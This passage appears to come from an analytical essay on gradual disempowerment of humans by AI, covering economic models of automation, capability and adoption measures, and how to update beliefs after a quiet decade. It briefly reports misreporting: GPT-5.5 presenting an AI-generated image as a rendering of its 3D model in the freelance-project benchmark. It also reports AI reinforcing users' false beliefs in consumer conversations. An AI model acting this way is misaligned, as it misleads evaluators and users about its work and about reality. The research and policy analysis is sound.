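*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a 2026 draft by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, is the most detailed attempt to tie this kind of model to historical data. They call tasks that limit production "weak links". They assume an elasticity of 0.3 rather than estimating it themselves, based mainly on a review of many earlier studies that found an average of 0.3. They also cite newer estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7.

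Those studies measure how easily capital as a whole can replace labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because firms can also move tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above 1, that share should have risen.

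All of the estimates are below 1, which favours a late threshold, but their range is wide enough to leave labour's share of income very uncertain. In the model with *K* = 100 and 90% of tasks automated, that share would be 97% with an elasticity of 0.3, 55% with 0.5 and 24% with 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If all tasks were equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them were 1, workers would have received about 19% of income in 2023, but they received 58%. This looks like a real-world example of the long period of limited change that the model predicts.

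The 81% is the weak part. Jones and Tonetti got their automation figures by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in different years, a measurement they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1. The prompt they published also covers only tasks that already existed in 1950. They treat newer kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, but if people have moved into truly new work, the real share of automated work is probably lower.

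Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, compared with Korinek and Suh's limit of 18% a year. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in their details, but automation would have to speed up roughly tenfold, and stay that fast, before it outpaced investment in this way.

It is much less clear when the last weak links might be automated. Jones and Tonetti make two projections with their model. In the first, which continues the historical trends of the whole business sector, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. For about 75 years, growth looks the same whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people, although workers end up with none of the income in the first case and all of it in the second. In the other projection, machines everywhere improve as fast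 as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, but the results still show how little these methods narrow down the date. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the numbers in the draft may change.

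*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a personal essay, attributes most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's large ones to weak links. A blog post from the optimists' side, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and predicts a long tail of hard-to-automate ones by extending a century of past trends. The post attributes the disagreement largely to different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. This is a good objection, because past machines such as looms could not learn other jobs, so each new bottleneck needed its own invention. An AI system that can learn most jobs might clear many bottlenecks at about the same time. Labour would then lose its value quickly even if the elasticity stayed at 0.3, because *b* would jump from 0.8 to nearly 1.

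People might keep economic leverage even after AI does most cognitive work, because physical work would still need them. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP and calculate that if AI did all of it with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than 20%. Roofers, nurses and electricians would become the bottleneck and would earn a larger share of income than before, at least until former office workers started competing for the same jobs. A milestone for the loss of economic leverage might therefore need to include the automation of most physical work too.

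### Good wages and a vanishing share

In a different model, workers could keep decent pay while their share of the economy shrinks to nothing. The model, from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses that he sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company. He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

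He shows that the economy eventually automates all of the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside AI. This happens because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not. If only people produced energy, for example, energy production would fall further behind everything else, and owners of computers could profit by using some of their computers to produce it. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

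Once computers can do a worker's job, employers pay the worker no more than it would cost to run those computers. Wages stay positive because computing power is never free, but they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages stay at least as high as they were before AGI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn the old wage, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would also need land, fuel and machines, and would have to outbid AI-run firms for them, in which case Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails. He expects AI to help increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm to wages, but he does not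 prove this. If he is right, the result would be close to relative disempowerment.

Restrepo gives no dates, but some of his figures suggest that AI might be able to do all work long before it actually does. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and that all of the world's computers together managed about 10<sup>21</sup> in early 2023. Eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and eight million times the capacity of those computers. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do a person's job, and if computing capacity doubled every year, computers would match the brains' total capacity between 2039 and 2046. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. For example, AI may need far less computing power than a brain for many jobs. But the milestone should measure how much work AI has taken over, because people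 might still be doing most of the work for a decade or more after AI first becomes able to do all of it.

How abruptly workers lose out also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate each kind of work only as it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If the limit is better algorithms, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and wages in an occupation fall suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only its workers could do. This could make the two readings hard to tell apart in national statistics. Wages might fall suddenly for translators in 2027, accountants in 2031 and surgeons in 2040. Each occupation would fit the threshold reading, but the average across occupations would decline step by step, as the incremental reading predicts.

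### From income to influence

None of these models includes a government or an election. They can show when employers would stop needing people, but the claim that people would then lose their influence needs a separate argument.

Doing valuable work is neither sufficient nor necessary for having influence. Enslaved people in the American South did work that their region's economy depended on, yet they had no vote and almost no legal rights. Retired people in today's democracies mostly earn no wages, but governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. However, those governments still need other people's labour, and nobody knows how well retired people's votes would protect them in a state that needed no one's.

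Kulveit and colleagues make a comparison to oil states, drawing on the theory of rentier states that political scientists developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, people who pay no tax get less involved in politics because the state isn't spending their money. A state with its own income can also hand it out to the people whose loyalty it needs, such as the army and wealthy families. The paper describes the reverse process in South Korea and Taiwan, where governments needed educated workers to develop their economies. Kulveit and colleagues say this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

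The paper cites this theory without testing it. Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides taxation, so their politics alone are not enough evidence of what losing taxpayers does. AI companies also differ from oil fields as a source of revenue, because a government can seize an oil field, whereas a large AI company can threaten to build its next data centre abroad. Citizens might therefore lose influence as the comparison suggests, but someone other than the government might gain it.

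If the theory is right, its timing depends on the same elasticity as before. In the model with *K* = 100 and an elasticity of 0.5, a government that taxes wages and profits at the same rate still gets 99% of its revenue from workers when machines do half of the tasks, and 55% when they do 90%. With an elasticity of 2, it already gets 77% of its revenue from capital when machines do 10% of the tasks. If labour's share fell late, governments would depend on workers' taxes until late as well.

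Ownership could keep people influential even after most cognitive work is automated. In the model with 99% of tasks automated, output is about 100 times its starting level and wages make up 1% of it. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, people would be very rich, and companies would still have to sell them what they wanted. If a few families owned the machines, everyone else would earn the same wage as before automation. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

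Kulveit and colleagues reasonably worry that this kind of solution would leave people dependent on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. A government could punish a city for its protests by stopping the payments. Shares that people own outright would be safer than a payment that parliament sets every year, but property rights also depend on courts and police. This solution works best if people put it in place while the state still needs them.

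People could also lose influence while their wages are still rising, if politicians come to rely on AI to write the laws. The task model allows for this because it doesn't specify which tasks are automated first. Imagine two countries where machines do 90% of the tasks and wages are 31 times what they were. In one, people still judge court cases, set budgets and command the police. In the other, AI does the governing, and the tasks left to people include roofing and nursing. Wages and labour's share are the same in both. People in the second country could still halt the economy by going on strike, but they would have little part in everyday decisions.

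Reserving some jobs for people might help. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with examples including priests, judges and lawmakers, and show that enough of them can keep human labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. For human influence, which jobs a society reserves would matter much more than how many. A few thousand judges and legislators would have almost no effect on the average wage, but they might do a lot to keep people in charge, provided they didn't just approve whatever AI proposed.

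In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the large economic gains must wait until machines can handle the vast majority of weak links, but that the risks might come sooner, because damage to a single essential link can cause great harm. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The same reasoning applies to the robot army that worries Duvenaud, which could remove a vital check on a government even if labour's share of income barely changed.

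Labour's share of income also doesn't show how that income is divided among workers. The simple model assumes that anyone can do any of the remaining human tasks, so 55% of income at 90% automation goes to workers in general. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of superstar workers can earn ever higher wages while most other people's work loses nearly all its value. A country could then have a high labour share even though most of its people had no bargaining power left.

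## Measuring how far AI has come: capability, adoption and substitution

To use a prediction tied to a capability milestone, we need a way to tell how close AI is to that milestone. People cite test scores, surveys of firms and layoff counts as evidence, but these measure different stages. AI first becomes able to do a task in a test, then organisations use it for that task, then it does the task in place of people, and eventually people can't manage without it. Years can pass between stages.

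### From a test result to dependence

Suppose that in 2027 AI matches an insurance company's claims handlers on a set of old claims. The company buys the system in 2029, after its lawyers have settled who is liable for mistakes. For three years the handlers check everything the AI proposes. In 2032 the company lets it handle most claims alone and stops replacing handlers who retire. By 2042 hardly anyone in the company has ever settled a complicated claim without AI, so claims would go unpaid if the system failed, whereas in 2030 the staff could have taken over the next morning.

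Each delay has its own causes. High prices, software that can't read old records, and regulators can all hold up adoption. Substitution happens only once managers trust the results enough to stop checking them, and often only after they have reorganised the work. Dependence develops as skills disappear, which has more to do with retirement and training than with AI. So the length of one delay is a poor guide to the length of the next. A translation agency might adopt AI and replace its translators within a year, while a bank might adopt AI just as fast and keep its staff for a decade. People can also come to depend on AI that has replaced nobody. A programmer, for example, might keep her job but lose the ability to write code unaided.

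*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes between capability, deployment and changes in society. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and it treats the second date as including deployment. But both survey questions asked when automation would be feasible, not when it would happen, so the 69-year gap does not measure an expected delay in adoption. Machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job, so the gap shows how much the answers depend on the question. The 2116 date was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, so the researchers' views on it are not very stable.

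### What AI can do in tests

The best-known capability measure is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. People with suitable expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

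$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* measures how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

An AI system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours still fails at half of the tasks that take a person two working days. The horizon is much shorter if the system has to succeed 80% of the time. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, but its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to a chart that the technology writer Ramez Naam reproduces.

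METR said in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports second-hand, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's own post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

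The models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Much paid cognitive work, such as managing a team or deciding which product to build, has no automatic check.

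*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizon's doubling time barely changes when the analysis allows for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

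An error by a factor of 2.3 is tolerable for dating a milestone, because it would move the date by only about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to do most cognitive work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how its results corresponded to real-world impact.

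The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks do, but its points have no natural meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), an essay on the vertical axis of such charts, argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If a prediction used a score of 180 as its milestone, everyone would know when AI had reached it, but nobody could say in advance how many jobs AI could then do.

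### Tests that resemble paid work

Real work seems to be harder for AI than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of these task lengths based on capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled people, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure, because some requests were ambiguous or impossible.

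A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest pace real work would catch up with today's estimates in a year and a half. Naam thinks it will take much longer because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast. Four months at one company is a short period for inferring a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that METR's doubling time applies to useful work.

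The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients once paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs. The index consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

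The best AI agent managed 2.5% of the index's 240 projects (six) when the index came out in October 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 managed 15.8% (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Grading is hard to automate because checking the work requires much the same skills as doing it. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25%. GPT-5.5 had presented an AI-generated image as a rendering of its 3D model, which a judge can catch only by opening the model.

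AI is no less successful at these freelance projects when they take people longer. Fable 5 can finish some work that would take a person hours, but models still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A time horizon is therefore of little use for measuring AI's progress on this kind of work, and AI could reach a milestone based on METR's measure at a very different time from one based on freelance projects.

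Even a score of 100% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* would not mean that AI had replaced freelancers. Its projects exclude physical work, work whose results take a long time to judge, and anything that requires talking to the client. Each project also comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas a real client may not know what they want. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores on this and two similar benchmarks would not imply that AI can do whole digital professions.

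For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list. They found that AI gets better at many tasks at once and mostly without sudden jumps. If this continues, AI could become able to do most office tasks without any single year standing out as the turning point. The study covers only text tasks that language models can attempt, so it provides little evidence about abrupt changes elsewhere.

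### Activity is not output

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is one of the few published attempts to measure how much of a type of work AI does. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an AI company is an unusually favourable workplace for AI because its work is digital and its staff build the tools.

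Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026. They did not check the 26%. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. But staff used AI mainly as an assistant and people still directed the research, so AI may have nearly doubled the pace of progress without replacing the company's researchers.

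Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The 1.9 figure also has weaknesses, because it comes from tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators get access to such evidence only when companies grant it.

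A study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang shows a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This is a small-scale example of the bottleneck argument, because someone still has to review the code, fix what it breaks and decide what is worth building. The share of code written by AI, which AI companies often publish, can therefore greatly exaggerate how far AI has replaced programmers.

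### How fast organisations change

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. The bureau has no AI product to sell, and it surveys businesses such as restaurants and builders as well as technology companies. But this figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm where one employee uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a firm that has automated its accounts.

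*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption. GPT-4 did well on the US bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

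Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines and retrained their workers, which took around forty years. They expect even more caution where mistakes can kill people, such as in medicine. They also question statistics that seem to show rapid adoption. In a 2024 survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

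One argument for expecting fast adoption is that people have been quick to try AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that about 53% of the population had taken up generative AI less than three years after its public launch, a faster start than PCs or the internet had. People already had the phones and laptops they needed, and a developer can give millions of users a better model overnight. Competition adds pressure to adopt, as it did for the hammer manufacturer. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a company's old records.

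That last point seems to matter most. The 53% figure is good evidence that people try AI quickly, but poor evidence that AI quickly replaces their work. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is plausible if organisations need people to redesign procedures, retrain staff and renegotiate contracts. If AI can do most of that too, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how long the change will take. AI's weak results on judgment and the gap between code and finished software favour the slower view, but both describe only current models.

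Knowing when half of firms will use AI gives little information about how much cognitive work it will do. By a rough calculation from the Census figures, the share of firms using AI will reach 50% in early 2031 if it keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, or in late 2029 if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. Two data points are far too few for a forecast, but in either case AI could be doing 5% or 40% of cognitive work in 2031.

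### What has happened to workers so far

Freelancing is a good place to look for early substitution because clients can stop commissioning work without firing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful.

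This could mean that experience has lost some of its value because AI lets cheaper workers produce similar results, which would fit the incremental reading. But freelancers can also use AI to write their profiles, and if all profiles sound equally good, clients will pay less attention to them even if experience matters as much as ever.

Some demand has moved rather than disappeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work, but the finding is plausible because clients who want to use AI often need someone to set it up.

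The best-known evidence on ordinary jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Using payroll records, they found that employment had fallen for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not for older workers in the same occupations. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

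A competing explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. That would have reduced jobs for junior programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared, whatever AI could do. The economists tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm and by repeating the analysis without technology firms. The gap remained, which makes interest rates less convincing as an explanation for all of it. But a firm that needs to save money might still cut junior analysts before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

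If AI is the cause, the gap matters more for the future than its size suggests. A firm that hires few 22-year-olds in 2026 will have few experienced 35-year-olds in 2039. Its present staff can still do the work without AI, so nobody would notice the firm's growing dependence on AI until those staff retired. Anticipatory disinvestment, as described by Kulveit and colleagues, is similar, but the training stops before AI can do the job.

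Counts of layoffs are less informative. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which US employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of US workers. The count misses firms that hire fewer people instead of laying workers off, and it includes cuts that firms blame on AI but would have made anyway.

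### What people's conversations with AI show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values.

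One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user in each of the three ways. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusion that the government is following them, or the user might let the AI make many decisions in different parts of life.

| Finding | Rate |
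|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 0.076%, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of them. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people could make the problem worse. In conversations that users had sent as feedback, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but different kinds of people may have started sending feedback.

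The study's researchers could see only single conversations, so they would miss a user who later regretted the advice and never mentioned it. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. For cases as rare as one in a thousand, a few such errors could change the rate a lot. The rates would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often friends or websites give similar advice.

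More importantly, a person can hold false beliefs and still vote, strike and earn a wage, so the study does not measure human influence over the economy or the state. It doesn't measure society's dependence on AI either, because under its definition, losing a skill is disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to the larger process: important work could drift away from human values if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone and the AI distorts what those teams value. The conversations can't show whether this is happening, but if the same method were applied to a random sample every year, a rise in the measured rate would be a useful early sign for the incremental reading.

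### Which measure fits the threshold reading

None of the regular measures directly tracks how much cognitive work AI does in place of people.

| Measure | What it measures | Who reports it | Latest value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of mostly software tasks that AI completes half of the time | METR | About a working week (November 2026, second-hand) | Says little about messy work or judgment |
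| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined benchmark scores | Epoch AI | 167 (September 2026) | Points have no real-world meaning |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that AI can complete to a professional standard | Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs | 15.8% (mid-2026) | Covers only self-contained projects, and no client uses the results |
| Census survey of firms | Firms that use AI at all | US Census Bureau | About 22% (July 2026) | Counts light and heavy use the same |
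| Anthropic's R&D index | Share of one company's AI research that AI leads | Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | The company's own AI does the rating |

The substitution share would fit the threshold reading best, because institutions need people less only when AI does the work. A test score or a firm's first subscription to an AI service doesn't change that need. Dependence on AI comes too late to serve as the condition, because by the time governments could no longer function without it, much of the predicted loss would already have happened.

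Measuring the substitution share is difficult even in one firm. Suppose that in 2025 a law firm spends $400,000 on wages for document review and $1.6 million on wages for legal advice. By 2030, AI does all of the review and reads ten times as many documents as the staff used to. The substitution share is 20%, because review made up 20% of the wage bill in 2025. The extra documents don't raise the share, since the firm would never have paid people to read them.

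Now suppose that AI also does half of the work on each piece of advice, and the firm responds by taking on twice as many clients, so all of its advisers keep their jobs. Payroll records would show only the 20%, but AI also does half of the work that made up the other 80%, so the substitution share is 60%. By this measure AI does most of the firm's cognitive work, yet the firm still needs its advisers. Employment statistics alone can therefore miss a lot of substitution, and "most" may be too low a threshold for a prediction about lost influence.

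To measure the substitution share for a whole country, a statistical office would have to record what a sample of workers did in a base year and what each task paid, then check regularly how much of that work AI now does. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate for all machines, which relied on ChatGPT's judgment, shows how uncertain such figures are. Nobody yet publishes a reliable substitution share for AI, so anyone who uses one as a milestone in a prediction has to specify who will measure it and how.

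## How much a decade without visible disempowerment should count

How much a decade without visible disempowerment should lower belief in gradual disempowerment depends mainly on why none was visible. Suppose that in late 2036, agreed measures show no clear AI-driven loss of human influence over the past ten years. Critics say the warnings were wrong. Proponents of the threshold reading answer that their theory still hasn't been tested, because AI never did most cognitive work. It could be hard to tell who is right unless someone has started to publish a reliable substitution share by then.

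### Four kinds of quiet decade

AI progress might stall, leaving the models of 2036 barely better than those of 2026 and AI doing 5% of cognitive work. A prediction of disempowerment by 2036 would then have failed, because a prediction with a date includes a forecast of AI progress. The incremental reading would lose only a little credibility, because it implies that so little substitution causes only small losses, which the measures could easily miss. The threshold reading would not have been tested.

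AI might also advance a long way while organisations hardly use it. For example, it might match lawyers and accountants in every test, but insurers refuse to cover its mistakes and professional rules require a human signature. The dated prediction fails again. The result for the threshold reading depends on how the milestone was worded. If the milestone was that AI *can* do most cognitive work, AI reached it and people kept their influence, which is evidence against that version. If it was that AI *does* most cognitive work, the milestone was not reached, so the prediction is void.

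Such a decade would still count against one part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues claim that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who don't. If capable AI sat unused for ten years, that pressure would seem weaker than they think.

A decade without visible disempowerment is most informative if AI does most cognitive work from early on and people keep their influence anyway, with voters still removing governments and those governments still overruling AI companies. This is strong evidence against both readings, provided there was enough time for losses to appear. If AI passed the milestone only in 2035, one year without visible losses afterwards is weak evidence.

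The measures must also be able to detect a loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and higher tax revenue while its citizens lost influence over it. Good figures on crime and growth would therefore not be enough to count a decade as one without disempowerment.

Finally, people might prevent disempowerment. Governments could keep human judges and officers, or resistance of the kind Jedlička expects could force companies to change course. The dated prediction fails in this case too. If the precautions stopped AI from doing most cognitive work, the threshold prediction is void. If AI passed the milestone and the precautions protected people afterwards, disempowerment was avoidable, but we still don't know whether it would have happened without them. Kulveit's group expects limits on AI to serve mostly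 as stopgaps, so limits that held for decades after the milestone would count against that view.

| Why the decade was quiet | Prediction of loss by 2036 | Incremental reading | Threshold reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalled | Failed | Slightly less likely | Untested |
| AI advanced but organisations hardly used it | Failed | Slightly less likely | Untested, unless the milestone requires only capability |
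| AI did most cognitive work and people kept their influence | Failed | Much less likely | Much less likely |
| Precautions or resistance worked | Failed | Depends on what would have happened without them | Depends on what would have happened without them |

In a real decade, AI use and precautions will probably both be uneven. AI could do most of the work in software companies and very little in hospitals, and one country could adopt strict precautions while its neighbour adopts none.

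### Working the case with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change someone's belief. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is the observation, the belief afterwards is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \times P(H)}{P(E \mid H) \times P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H) \times P(\text{not } H)}$$

Here *P(H)* is the belief in the hypothesis before the observation, and *P(E | H)* is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is *P(E | H)* divided by *P(E | not H)*. An observation that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio of 1 and leaves the belief unchanged.

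Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that someone initially gives the threshold reading a 30% chance of being true. If it is true and AI reaches the milestone early enough for effects to show within the decade, they expect an 80% chance of visible loss. In every other case, they expect a 2% chance that the measures show an AI-driven loss, for instance because of an error.

In 1,000 such hypothetical decades, the threshold reading is true in 300 and false in 700. If AI reaches the milestone early in all 1,000, 60 of the 300 are quiet, along with 686 of the 700. The threshold reading is therefore true in 60 of the 746 quiet decades, or about 8%.

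If AI never reaches the milestone, 294 of the 300 decades in which the threshold reading is true are quiet, and so are 686 of the 700 in which it is false. The reading is true in 294 of the 980 quiet decades, so a quiet decade leaves the probability of the threshold reading at 30%.

In practice, people may not know whether AI reached the milestone. If there is an even chance that it did, 150 of the 300 decades include the milestone, and 30 of those are quiet. Of the 150 without it, 147 are quiet. Together, these 177 decades make up about 21% of the 863 quiet ones.

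A quiet decade counts more against the incremental reading, because that reading predicts some damage whether or not AI reaches the milestone. Someone who gave it the same 30% at the start, and thought a quiet decade had a 30% chance if it were true, would lower their belief in it to about 12%.

| Hypothesis and situation | Chance of quiet if true | Chance of quiet if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
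|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reading, milestone not reached | 98% | 98% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Threshold reading, even chance that it was reached | 59% | 98% | 0.60 | 21% |
| Threshold reading, milestone reached early | 20% | 98% | 0.20 | 8% |
| Incremental reading | 30% | 98% | 0.31 | 12% |

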